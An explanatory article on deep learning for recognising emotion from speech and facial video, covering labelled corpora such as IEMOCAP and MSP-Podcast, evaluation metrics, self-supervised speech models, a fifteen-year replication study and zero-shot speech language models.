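# Deep learning for recognising emotion from speech and facial video: why it is used and how far it can be relied on

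## What does a computer do when it "recognises emotion"?

Emotion recognition software takes a recording of a person and returns a description of their emotion, usually a word such as "angry" but sometimes a number for how pleasant the emotion seems or how agitated the person seems. Speech emotion recognition works from the voice, and facial expression recognition works from an image or video of the face. Both belong to affective computing, the part of computer science that deals with human emotion. Since the mid-2010s, most new systems in both fields have been deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

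Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026), in *Unrequited Emotions*, recorded the purpose given in each of 88 papers on speech emotion recognition. The most common was to make machines, such as voice assistants at home or in cars, respond more naturally to their users. Sixteen papers gave health care as their purpose, almost always mental health. Others gave emergency and customer-service calls, where software might pick out a frightened or furious caller, and some gave education or entertainment. Carmakers and researchers have also hoped to detect drivers whose anger or distress makes them dangerous. Companies have put some of these ideas into use, but Wong and colleagues found that none of the six most popular speech corpora (collections of recordings with emotion labels) was built for the purpose of making machines respond more naturally.

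### One clip, from microphone to label

In a five-second recording from an improvised scene, an actress at the University of Southern California tells a friend that she is getting married. "He proposed. He proposed. Well, and I said yes, of course," she says, and laughs. *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) includes this turn along with the labels that evaluators gave it.

The microphone measured air pressure 48,000 times a second, so the five-second clip begins as 240,000 numbers. Developers commonly keep 16,000 a second, which leaves 80,000. A speech encoder, itself a neural network, then usually condenses those numbers into a much shorter list, and a small final component turns the list into one probability for each emotion in a fixed set (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, *VoxEmo*, 2026).

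Video cameras filmed the same turn. A facial system can treat the video as a series of still images, and in each image it first has to find the face. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in *AffectNet*, used one program to draw a box around each face and another to place 66 landmark points on it. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, fed their network a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, so each face arrived as 4,096 numbers. The last layer of such a network produces one raw score *z* per emotion, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

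$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every *q* is positive and together they add up to 1. If happiness gets the largest share, the software reports "happiness".

Nothing in this arithmetic contains any knowledge of what happiness looks or sounds like. People supply that. Three students watched the proposal scene with the sound on; one ticked "excited", one ticked "happy" and one ticked both. To train a network, developers run thousands of such labelled clips through it and compute, for each clip, how far its probabilities lie from the label. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss,

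$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where *p* is the label's share for emotion *k* and *q* is the network's probability for it. Suppose the label is simply "happy". If the network gives "happy" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole collection again and again.

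The trained network gives new recordings the labels that those people would probably have given them. If the students had consistently taken nervous laughter for joy, the network would output "joy" for nervous laughter. This would not lower its test scores, because the same students labelled the test recordings.

Speech large language models, which take in audio and answer in text, do not have a fixed set of output categories. Instead, developers list the permitted emotions in the instruction, and a program extracts the chosen word from the reply. These models also depend on human labels. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, including Audio Flamingo 3, whose training data include IEMOCAP.

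### Categories, ratings and muscle movements

The two usual output formats are based on two theories of emotion, which *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) treats as the field's dominant paradigms. One is the categorical theory of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people in all cultures share a handful of basic emotions. His classic list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Corpus builders usually add "neutral" and often one more, such as contempt or calm, which is why so many systems have six to eight classes. Many psychologists have criticised the list. Livingstone and Russo (2018) acknowledged these critics in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* but adopted the list as "a practical choice" for labelling. Many speech researchers use fewer classes. In Wong and colleagues' sample, angry, neutral,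 sad and happy were each used in about two thirds or more of the papers, while fear, the next most frequent, appeared in only 31%.

The other theory, associated with the psychologist James Russell, places emotions on continuous scales. Valence is how pleasant the emotion seems, arousal (or activation) is how calm or excited the person seems, and dominance is how much in control they seem. Two evaluators rated the proposal clip from 1 to 5 on each scale. Both gave it 5 for valence and 3 for dominance, while one gave it 4 for arousal and the other 5, an average of 4.5. To avoid disagreements over what the words mean, evaluators often choose from rows of cartoon figures, and a program converts their choices to numbers.

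Ratings capture differences that categories miss, such as the large difference in arousal between cold anger and hot anger. They can also follow emotion as it changes. For RECOLA, a corpus of video calls, six assistants at the Université de Fribourg rated arousal and valence continuously, with one value for every 40 milliseconds. Rating takes more effort, though, because raters need to understand the scales. Mollahosseini and colleagues judged valence and arousal too demanding for anonymous online workers and hired twelve annotators instead.

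Faces can also be described in a third way, by their movements, without any claim about emotion. The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman developed in the 1970s, breaks every facial movement into numbered action units. Action unit 6 raises the cheeks and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A coder who writes "6 + 12" has recorded a movement, and inferring an emotion from it requires a further rule. Under one published rule set, EMFACS, the pair indicates happiness. A shop assistant smiling at a rude customer may well produce the same code, which would correctly describe the movement even if the assistant were not happy.

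Action units never became the main training target, largely because of cost. Coding them takes professional training, while Barsoum and colleagues put the price of an ordinary emotion tag from an online worker at one or two US cents. Coding is also harder when people talk. Livingstone and Russo rejected muscle coding for their actors because the mouth movements for speech mix with those for emotion.

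### Whose emotion the label describes

A label of "happy" on the proposal clip could refer to three things. The first is felt emotion, what the actress herself experienced, which we can only guess because the engagement was fictional. The second is expressed emotion, what she was supposed to show, which the scenario specified as happiness. The third is perceived emotion, what the three students judged from the screen.

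Researchers have often used "ground truth" to mean the emotion a speaker was asked to express, the emotion listeners perceived, or the emotion the speaker felt. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) measured how often the first two differ. They used an Italian corpus, Emozionalmente, in which 431 speakers acted out seven emotions and five listeners judged each of the 6,902 clips. The listeners' most frequent answer matched the requested emotion for 79% of clips, while individual listeners matched it 66% of the time. Neither figure measures what the speakers felt, which is much harder to determine.

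The kind of label a corpus carries depends mostly on how its makers got the recordings. In acted data, somebody told the speaker what to show. The actors in RAVDESS, for instance, speak the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" in eight emotional versions, and the label is the instruction. Livingstone and Russo also asked them to bring on the emotion first, by method acting if they liked, which blurs the line between expressed and felt emotion. Naturalistic data are recordings that people made for some other purpose, such as podcasts, so there was no instruction and the label has to come from listeners. Of the 35 speech corpora that Zhang and colleagues gathered, 28 are acted, and most of these carry only expressed labels; all seven naturalistic ones carry perceived labels. A network trained on RAVDESS therefore learns to predict which emotion an actor was told to show, while one trained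 on podcasts learns to predict which emotion listeners will hear.

Audiences disagree, and developers have to decide what to do about it. Giordano and colleagues give the example of a clip that three listeners hear as joy and two as surprise. A hard label keeps the winner and throws the rest away: joy. A soft label keeps the proportions, so that each emotion gets

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

where *n* is its number of votes and *N* the number of listeners. Here that is 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise.

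The choice between hard and soft labels changes what the network learns. Suppose one network gives joy 0.99 and surprise 0.01, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Under the hard label, the first has a loss of 0.01 and the second 0.51, so training pushes towards certainty. Under the soft label, the first has a loss of 1.85 and the second 0.67, so training pushes towards the listeners' actual split.

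Hard labels also need a rule for ties. In the proposal clip, "excited" and "happy" have two ticks each. IEMOCAP's rule requires a unique winner, so the clip gets no hard label. But researchers often merge "excited" into "happy" when they use the corpus, as *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) did. The vote for "happy" is then unanimous, and a clip that had no hard label becomes a clear example of happiness.

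### The corpora that recur

A few collections turn up again and again in the research. Five contain speech:

- IEMOCAP has about twelve hours of scripted and improvised English dialogue by ten actors, with category labels from three evaluators per turn and ratings for most of it.
- MSP-Podcast, which Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, completed after ten years' work, has 409 hours of English podcast speech from more than 3,600 speakers, with both categories and ratings from at least five people per clip.
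- RAVDESS has 7,356 sound and video recordings of 24 Toronto actors speaking and singing two fixed sentences.
- EmoDB has ten German actors speaking ten sentences in seven emotions, 535 recordings in all by the count in *Fusing Visual Attention CNN and Bag of Visual Words*; its makers wanted it for speech synthesis.
- RECOLA, from the Université de Fribourg, has 9.5 hours of sound, video, heart and skin recordings of 46 French speakers working in pairs online. Their behaviour was spontaneous, although they were taking part in a study.

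The other three contain photographs of faces:

- AffectNet has more than a million faces from web searches, about 450,000 of them with hand-made labels for category, valence and arousal, usually from a single annotator.
- FERPlus has new labels for the roughly 36,000 small grey images of an older set, FER-2013, with ten online workers tagging each face.
- RAF-DB has about 30,000 faces from the internet, with some forty people labelling each one.

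To build the MSP-Podcast corpus, Busso and colleagues cut podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge the emotion and short enough that it probably stays the same. They discarded turns with music, noise or a second voice. Most of the remaining turns were likely to be neutral, so they ran existing emotion recognition models over millions of turns and sent the ones with promising scores to the raters. Only 28% of turns in the finished corpus are labelled neutral, far fewer than in ordinary talk, so the corpus is naturalistic in its speech but not in its mixture of emotions.

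### How researchers score a system

Researchers test a system on labelled clips that they kept out of its training, and count how often its output agrees with the label. Accuracy is the plainest score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{clips with the correct label}}{\text{all clips}}$$

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the others. Suppose a test has 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones, and a program answers "neutral" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but it never detects anger.

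Unweighted average recall, or UAR, exposes this. The recall of a class is the share of its clips that the system gets right, and UAR is the plain average of the recalls over all *K* classes:

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct clips in class } k}{\text{all clips in class } k}$$

The always-neutral program has a recall of 100% on neutral and 0% on angry, so its UAR is 50%, the same as guessing between two classes. A program that gets 60 of the neutral clips and 8 of the angry ones right has an accuracy of only 68% but a UAR of 73%, and anyone looking for angry callers would prefer it. The UAR from guessing falls as the number of classes rises (25% with four, 12.5% with eight), so a UAR means little unless the number of classes is given. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call UAR the standard score in speech emotion recognition since 2009, when the field held its first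 public contest. Some papers call accuracy "weighted accuracy" and UAR "unweighted accuracy", which often causes confusion.

Ratings need another score, since a prediction of 4.9 for a label of 5 is nearly perfect and a prediction of 1 is not. The usual one is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

Here *x* stands for the predictions and *y* for the labels, *μ* is a mean, *σ* a standard deviation (how widely the values spread), and *ρ* the ordinary correlation between *x* and *y*. Perfect agreement gives a CCC of 1. Ordinary correlation only measures whether predictions and labels rise and fall together, while CCC also falls when the predictions have the wrong mean or spread. If the labels have a standard deviation of 1 and a system tracks them exactly but always one point too high, the correlation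 is still 1 but the CCC is 2/3. If the correlation is 1 and the mean is right, but the predictions spread only half as widely as the labels, the CCC is 0.8. A system that outputs the average rating for every clip scores 0, because its predictions do not vary.

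## Why was deep learning applied to emotion in speech, and how much did it gain?

Until the mid-2010s, most builders of speech emotion software chose by hand which properties of the voice to measure, such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate. A small statistical model then learned how those measurements related to the emotion labels. A deep network can also learn what to measure, directly from recordings.

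Deep learning was attractive because nobody had a reliable list of cues to emotion in speech. Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, compared emotional speech in Mandarin, German and English. Happy sentences had the highest average pitch in Mandarin, while angry ones did in German and English, though the differences between emotions in English were not statistically significant. Across all three languages, emotion accounted for about 8% of the variation in average pitch, and the speaker's language and gender for about 79%. The German recordings all come from one male actor, so some of the difference between languages may be a difference between speakers, but either way a rule such as "high pitch means anger" is unreliable.

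Speech also conveys emotion through changes over time. A sentence that begins calmly and ends in a shout can have the same average loudness as one spoken fairly loudly throughout, and a program that uses only averages will treat them alike. Recurrent networks, which process a recording piece by piece and keep a memory of what came before, seemed a natural solution.

Deep learning was already used for speech recognition, and networks trained to turn speech into text contained a lot of information about voices that emotion researchers could reuse. *ASR-based Features for Emotion Recognition* (2018) used the internal activity of one such network to estimate arousal and valence.

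Labelled emotional speech is scarce. Of the 35 corpora that Zhang and colleagues gathered, 16 hold less than two hours of usable speech. A network with millions of parameters can memorise two hours of recordings without learning anything that carries over to a new speaker, which is a good reason to keep using hand-designed measurements. But the shortage is also the best argument for using a network that has already learned about speech from other data. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trace neural networks in this field back to 1998, when a small one learned to separate two emotional classes. The networks then became deeper and, later, were trained on more unlabelled speech.

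### Features designed by hand

The usual tool was openSMILE, whose best-known feature sets go back to the 2009 Interspeech Emotion Challenge. It cuts a recording into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures each frame's pitch, energy, jitter (how unevenly the vocal folds vibrate from one cycle to the next), shimmer (how much the loudness varies from cycle to cycle) and other properties. It then summarises each measurement over the whole utterance by its mean, standard deviation, extremes and other statistics. Every clip, long or short, becomes a list of numbers of the same length, which a small network can take as input.

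The 2009 list had 384 numbers. Organisers of later challenges expanded it to 6,373, while another group cut it down to 88 that experts considered meaningful, known as eGeMAPS. All these summaries discard the order of events. To preserve that order, researchers also fed the frame-by-frame measurements to recurrent networks.

### Features that the network learns

The next generation replaced the list with a spectrogram, a picture that shows time along one axis, frequency along the other, and energy as brightness. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical network of this kind, CNN14. Its spectrogram has 64 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so a five-second clip becomes a grid of roughly 64 by 500. A convolutional layer slides three-by-three filters across the grid, and each filter responds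 to one local pattern, such as a rising band of energy. Further layers combine these patterns into larger ones, and at the end the network averages over time.

Since a spectrogram is an image, researchers could start from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and some still do. Others started from networks trained to tag sounds or identify speakers in YouTube recordings.

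In 2016 Trigeorgis and colleagues dropped the spectrogram too, and fed the raw waveform into an "end-to-end" network. Convolutional layers extracted patterns from the waveform, recurrent layers followed those patterns over time, and training adjusted both together to predict emotion. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that such networks did especially well at continuous rating, where the system must give a value for every short slice of speech, as in RECOLA.

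Valence (how pleased a speaker sounds) was still hard to recognise. When Wagner and colleagues trained CNN14 from scratch on 62 hours of MSP-Podcast, it reached a CCC of .658 for arousal (how worked up the speaker sounds) but only .248 for valence.

### Learning from unlabelled speech

Self-supervised pre-training gets around the shortage of labels by training a network on a task that needs none. The two models that speech emotion researchers have used most are wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski and colleagues, 2020) and HuBERT (2021). In both, seven convolutional layers turn the raw waveform into a list of 512 numbers for every 20 milliseconds, so a five-second clip gives about 250 lists. A transformer then processes the whole sequence through a stack of layers in which every position can draw on every other. The base version has 12 transformer layers and 95 million parameters, and the large version has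 24 layers and 317 million.

For wav2vec 2.0, the task is to fill in gaps. The training program blanks out some of the time steps before they reach the transformer. Separately, it replaces the true sound at each blanked step by a combination of entries from a learned codebook, a limited inventory of sound types. The transformer must then pick out the true entry from a line-up that also contains 100 wrong ones from elsewhere in the same recording. The loss for one blanked step *t* is

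$$L_t = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(c_t,\,q_t)/\kappa}}{\sum_{q'} e^{\cos(c_t,\,q')/\kappa}}$$

Here *c* is the transformer's output, *q* is the true entry, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and *κ* is a constant, 0.1, that magnifies the differences between cosines. If the output is equally close to all the candidates, the loss is log 101, or about 4.6. If the cosine is 0.8 for the true entry and 0.2 for each wrong one, the true entry makes up 80% of the sum and the loss falls to 0.22. Another term encourages the use of many different codebook entries, since otherwise the network could make the task trivial by representing every sound in the same way.

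HuBERT replaces the line-up with classification. A clustering program first groups short stretches of speech by their acoustics, and the network then predicts the group of each blanked stretch. The loss is the cross-entropy from the previous section, with sound groups in place of emotions. In later rounds, the program clusters the network's internal outputs instead of the acoustics, which gives better groups.

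Neither task is about emotion, but a network has to learn a lot about how voices behave and which sounds follow which to guess a missing piece of speech. It can learn this from tens of thousands of hours of audiobooks and phone calls.

Fine-tuning then adapts the network to emotion. Wagner and colleagues averaged the transformer's final outputs over time and passed the average through one small hidden layer to predict arousal, dominance and valence. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained everything above them for five passes through MSP-Podcast. Their loss was one minus the CCC, so training directly optimised the score they reported. Their best model was pre-trained on about 63,000 hours of unlabelled speech, roughly a thousand times as much as the labelled set.

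| System, tested on MSP-Podcast | Arousal CCC | Dominance CCC | Valence CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14, trained from scratch | .658 | .564 | .248 |
| Earlier system by Li and colleagues | .745 | .655 | .377 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, without pre-training | .624 | .471 | .123 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, with pre-training | .745 | .634 | .635 |

On arousal and dominance, the transformer only matched the results of Li and colleagues. Nearly all the improvement was in valence, and it came from pre-training. Without pre-training, the same network did worse than the convolutional one on all three ratings. The pre-trained model also did better than CNN14 on IEMOCAP, a corpus it had not been trained on, with a CCC of .663 for arousal and .448 for valence, against .431 and .259. These results made wav2vec 2.0 and related models the default in the field from 2022.

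Fine-tuning now needs less computing power. Sampath, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers*, point out that the CCC is calculated over a group of clips, so the program has to load many at once, typically 32, which can exhaust the memory of an ordinary graphics card. They found that training only the last three of the base model's twelve transformer layers worked as well as training all of them. Training only one layer barely lowered the score for arousal, but lowered the score for valence from .567 to .458. Earlier work had linked the lowest layers of these networks to acoustics, the middle ones to speech sounds and the highest to meaning, so the network may be judging valence partly from meaning.

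### What the valence gain consists of

Wagner and colleagues confirmed that their best model used words to judge valence. They had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of their test clips in a neutral voice, so any emotion left in the recordings was in the words. The model still reached a valence CCC of .426 on the synthetic clips. When they froze the transformer layers during fine-tuning and trained only the small final part, the score on those clips was close to zero, so the network learned to use language during fine-tuning on the emotion labels.

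Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, repeated the test on the whole test set, using a synthetic voice to read out automatic transcripts in which about a third of the words were wrong. The valence score was .386, slightly above the .377 that Li and colleagues had obtained from the real voices, while arousal fell to .041 and dominance to .048.

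They also synthesised made-up sentences about air travel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average predicted valence was .395 for negative sentences like "That was a dreadful flight", .565 for neutral ones and .692 for positive ones. Words such as "really" and "somewhat" made almost no difference. Negation lowered the predicted valence of every kind of sentence, even negative ones, where "not dreadful" ought to raise it. Only the drop for neutral sentences was statistically significant. A plausible cause is that clips with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence labels in the training data, so the network seems to have learned to associate negation with lower valence.

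Brazier and Rouas (2024), in *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same thing when they applied a released version of Wagner and colleagues' model to synthetic readings of sentences from books. The arousal predictions clustered around the middle of the scale, while the valence predictions varied with the vocabulary.

A system that predicts raters' judgements should probably use words as well as the voice, since listeners do and the MSP-Podcast raters heard the words. But this means the networks improved by becoming fairly good at sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) without a transcript, rather than by discovering a hidden sign of pleasure in the voice. That ability depends on the language. Wagner and colleagues tested a model pre-trained on more than 400,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and its valence CCC on English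 podcasts was only .359, far below that of models pre-trained on a fraction as much speech in English. Networks that use words can also infer the emotion from the script when actors speak set lines, as they do in part of the IEMOCAP corpus.

### Fifteen years, run again

Every team in the 2024 speech emotion challenge at Odyssey, a conference on speaker and language recognition, relied heavily on deep networks. But it was hard to say how much the field had progressed, because researchers usually compare a new model with a few recent ones, on whichever corpus is popular at the time. In a 2025 replication, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore trained 43 audio models from every generation with the same training settings. They then took the five best for each task and searched over optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes.

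They went back to the 2009 challenge data, FAU-AIBO, a corpus of German schoolchildren talking to a Sony robot dog. Five raters had marked each word, and the organisers had merged the marks into two classes (negative or not) or five (anger, emphatic, neutral, motherese and the rest). Motherese is the voice people use with babies and pets. The children in the test set went to a different school from those in the training set.

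| FAU-AIBO, unweighted average recall | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, 2009 | .677 | .382 |
| Challenge winners, 2009 | .703 | .417 |
| Best 2009 entries combined | .712 | .440 |
| Best model in the replication, 2025 | .717 | .454 |

It is hard to argue that deep learning has achieved much on this corpus. It beat the baseline by 4 points on two classes and 7 on five, but it beat the combined 2009 entries by only half a point and 1.4 points, and both of those combined scores lie inside the confidence intervals of the new ones. Even these small gains overstate the newer models' advantage, because the researchers kept whichever setting scored best on the test set, to see the most optimistic result possible, while the 2009 teams had only 25 attempts each.

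The results were different on podcast speech. On MSP-Podcast, with four emotions and a chance score of .250, the best hand-designed features scored .505 under the fixed recipe, compared with .537 for the best convolutional network on spectrograms and .570 for HuBERT large. After tuning, HuBERT reached .624 and a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model reached .650, the best result of the study. The wav2vec 2.0 model had an advantage, because Wagner and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on the arousal, dominance and valence ratings of an earlier release of the same corpus. Only the five leading models got the extra tuning, so the 14-point gap over hand-designed features is probably somewhat too large. The gain is still real, and most of it came with pre-training.

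Words again explain much of why the same models help so much on podcasts and so little on children's speech. In the replication, Llama-2 read only the podcast transcripts and scored .564, nearly level with HuBERT under the fixed recipe. What children say to a robot dog is much more limited, so a network has less to pick up. The language matters too. The 12-layer model had no German in its pre-training, while the best model on the five-class task was the smallest version of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained to transcribe German and many other languages.

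Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then tested whether newer or larger models generally scored higher, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 43 models, the correlation between score and year of publication was .12 and .09 on the two FAU-AIBO tasks and .05 on the podcasts. The correlation between score and number of parameters was between -.08 and .09. The confidence intervals run from about -.3 to above .3, so a moderate trend in either direction is still possible.

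Those correlations should be treated with some caution, because ten of the 43 models scored exactly .250 on the podcasts, which means they learned nothing. The ten included wav2vec 2.0 base and large and HuBERT base, which Wagner and colleagues had trained successfully with batches of 32 clips. The replication used batches of 4 because most of its hardware could not hold more. These failures look like a problem with the training setup, and they lower the scores of several recent models. The tuning results also show the effect of training settings, which alone changed HuBERT large's score by more than five points. The study is therefore only weak evidence that newer networks are no better, but it is strong evidence that a gain of two or three points in a new paper may come from careful tuning.

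It also casts doubt on one of the original reasons for using deep learning. If cues are spread over time, a recurrent network that follows the measurements frame by frame should beat a simple network given only a summary of them. On the podcasts, both scored about .50. When the researchers tested the podcast-trained models on EmoDB, the German acted corpus, the simple network usually scored higher, by 13 to 19 points with four of the feature sets.

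Their other checks, all on models that had trained on the podcasts unless noted, gave a mixed picture:

- With city noise as loud as the speech, the leading model fell from .609 to .546. Models that did well on clean sound also did well in noise, but newer or larger ones did not resist it better. Milder noise does little harm: Wagner and colleagues found that background sounds 100 times weaker than the speech lowered their best model's CCC by less than .04.
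- On other corpora, the leading model scored .806 on EmoDB, higher than on its home corpus, and .617 on IEMOCAP. The researchers put the high EmoDB score down to its acted, textbook emotions. The ranking of models stayed much the same from one corpus to the next.
- Across speakers, they measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if the system works equally well for everyone and 1 if one person gets all the benefit. The average was .33 on the podcasts and .08 and .14 on the two FAU-AIBO tasks. On the podcasts, models with better scores were also somewhat more equal. On FAU-AIBO, larger and newer models tended to be less equal.

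Perhaps the most troubling finding is that disagreement among people only weakly predicted disagreement among models. In FAU-AIBO, where five raters labelled each clip, the correlation between the two was only .33 for two classes and .20 for five. Models that matched the raters more closely on which clips were difficult did not score higher and, if anything, scored lower. A system can therefore have a good average score while failing on clips that any person would find easy, and users will notice those failures most.

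The researchers also tested how well they could recover ordinary acoustic measurements from the networks' internal layers, and the results suggest where there may be room to improve. For the best model, the correlation was .96 for a clip's average pitch but only .24 for its variation in pitch, which openSMILE has always computed directly. Rises and falls in pitch are among the things that make a voice sound emotional.

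### Asking a language model

The newest approach replaces the emotion classifier with a speech language model, which joins an audio encoder to a language model. Developers can ask it about emotion without first training it on an emotion corpus, which is called zero-shot use. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two such models, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 corpora in 15 languages. Both use Whisper's encoder and a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

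Their main score was macro-F1. For each emotion, take the precision *P*, the share of the system's "angry" answers that are correct, and the recall *R*, the share of angry clips that it finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average over emotions, here in per cent. UAR averages recall alone, whereas macro-F1 also counts the precision for each emotion.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected the scores. The researchers tested five versions. The simplest asked for an emotion straight away, and the others asked the model first to transcribe the speech, describe how it sounded, do both, or do both and explain its reasoning. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst versions were more than 20 points apart on 11 corpora. On TESS, a Canadian corpus with two actresses, its scores ranged from 25 to 74. Asking for a transcript first cut its score on the acted corpus CREMA-D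 from 66 to 20, but raised it on six of the seven naturalistic corpora. This fits the results above. Actors in most of the acted corpora say the same sentences in every emotion, so the words don't reveal the emotion, whereas the words in a podcast reveal a lot about it. Audio Flamingo 3 did not follow this pattern, and scored lower with the transcript on every naturalistic corpus. The longer instructions rarely helped either model.

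Even with the best wording for each corpus, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio scored below ordinary supervised networks on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible. On eight corpora, neither model reached 20%. Some of the better zero-shot results may be too high, because Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on IEMOCAP and MELD, and Alibaba has not disclosed what Qwen2-Audio was trained on.

Both models improved when Zhang and colleagues trained less than 0.15% of each model's parameters on each corpus. Qwen2-Audio gained 24 points on average, beating the supervised reference on 10 of the 30 corpora and coming within 3 points on another 5. It did best on large corpora and never beat the reference on one with fewer than 1,000 clips, so small corpora remain a problem. Audio Flamingo 3 gained less and never beat the reference. After training, Qwen2-Audio still did better on acted speech than on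 natural speech, averaging 66% on acted corpora and 40% on naturalistic ones. It reached 91% on CREMA-D, which is acted, but 29% on the naturalistic MSP-Podcast with eight emotions. Zhang and colleagues tested only these two models, which are small by current standards, and leave open whether larger ones would do better.

Their one claim in favour of the zero-shot models is that these models "uniquely align with human subjective distributions". They reason that a classifier trained on hard labels learns to pick a single emotion, whereas a language model may reproduce the spread of listeners' votes. To test this, they asked the models for a percentage per emotion and compared the answers with the actual votes in five corpora. They also tried an ensemble that counts the answer to each of the five instructions as one vote.

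The evidence for this is weak. The researchers ran no supervised network through the same measures, so the word "uniquely" is unsupported, and developers who want the spread of votes can train a classifier on soft labels. The distances are also large. By one measure, for Qwen2-Audio on the main MSP-Podcast test set, 72% of the votes would have to move to another emotion for the two distributions to match when the model gave its percentages directly, and 60% for the ensemble.

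When the instruction also asked for a description of the sound, the scoring program could not parse 93% of Qwen2-Audio's replies, on average over the corpora, and filled in equal percentages for every emotion instead. This accidentally created a baseline mostly without information about the clips. It missed the human votes by 69%, slightly less than the model's direct estimates did, and on mean squared error it also beat the ensemble. On CREMA-D, where actors perform the emotions clearly, the ensemble did much better than equal percentages, missing by 39% against 55%.

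## How does deep learning read emotion from facial video, and does adding the voice help?

Software that recognises emotion in video usually treats a clip as a series of still images. It finds the face in each frame, turns each face into a list of numbers, tracks how those numbers change, and outputs an emotion or a rating. Researchers can add the voice at several stages of this process. Whether the voice helps depends a lot on what the system has to predict.

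### From frame to label

Schoneveld, Othmani and Abdelkawy (2021), in *Leveraging Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition*, used a small detection network, MTCNN, to find the face in each frame and crop it to a colour image of 140 by 140 pixels. Many systems then align the crop by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and rotating and scaling the image so that these are in the same place in every image. Without alignment, the network has to learn that a smile on a tilted head is still a smile. Cropping mistakes affect the final result, because later steps cannot recover a mouth that was cut off.

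A second network converts each crop into a list of numbers. Often it is a convolutional network, which works on a face much as CNN14 works on a spectrogram: early layers respond to edges, and later ones to larger shapes such as a raised lip corner. A popular choice, ResNet-50, has 50 layers. Networks that deep are hard to train, so ResNet adds the input of each block back to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

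The block then only has to learn a correction, *F*, which can stay close to zero if no correction is useful. The main alternative is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, so even the first layer can relate the eyebrows to the mouth. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches.

A single frame can mislead, since a person saying "oh" may look surprised for an instant, so the next component models change over time. It rarely gets every frame. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 video systems, 12 of which sample 16 frames from each clip, so a very brief expression can fall between samples. Some systems pass the frames to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control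 how much of its memory to keep and how much of the new frame to add. Others use a transformer over the frames. The final layer outputs either ratings or softmax probabilities for a set of emotions. The network of Schoneveld and colleagues, for example, rates arousal and valence, each from -1 to 1.

### Learned features, and the identity that comes with them

Before deep networks, researchers described faces with general-purpose image measurements. Local binary patterns record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, and histograms of oriented gradients count the directions of edges in each small region. Other systems measured distances between facial landmarks, which only works if the landmarks are placed correctly. These measurements are fairly stable in a laboratory, where everybody faces the camera in the same light. In photographs from the web, a shadow, a beard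 or a turned head can change them more than a smile does. Nobody can list in advance which changes to ignore, but a convolutional network can learn this from examples. Georgiou and colleagues report consistent gains from switching to such networks, both in the laboratory and outside it.

There are still far fewer photographs labelled with an expression than with a person's name, so many researchers start from a network already trained to identify people. At least 13 of the 26 still-image systems in Georgiou and colleagues' comparison began this way, most of them with networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs.

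Face recognition is an odd preparation for recognising emotion, because its training pushes the network to give the same output for a person whether they are smiling or frowning, and different outputs for two people with the same smile. The network learns to analyse faces in detail, but it represents identity best. Schoneveld and colleagues kept only the lower and middle part of one such network, FaceNet, and trained five new blocks on top.

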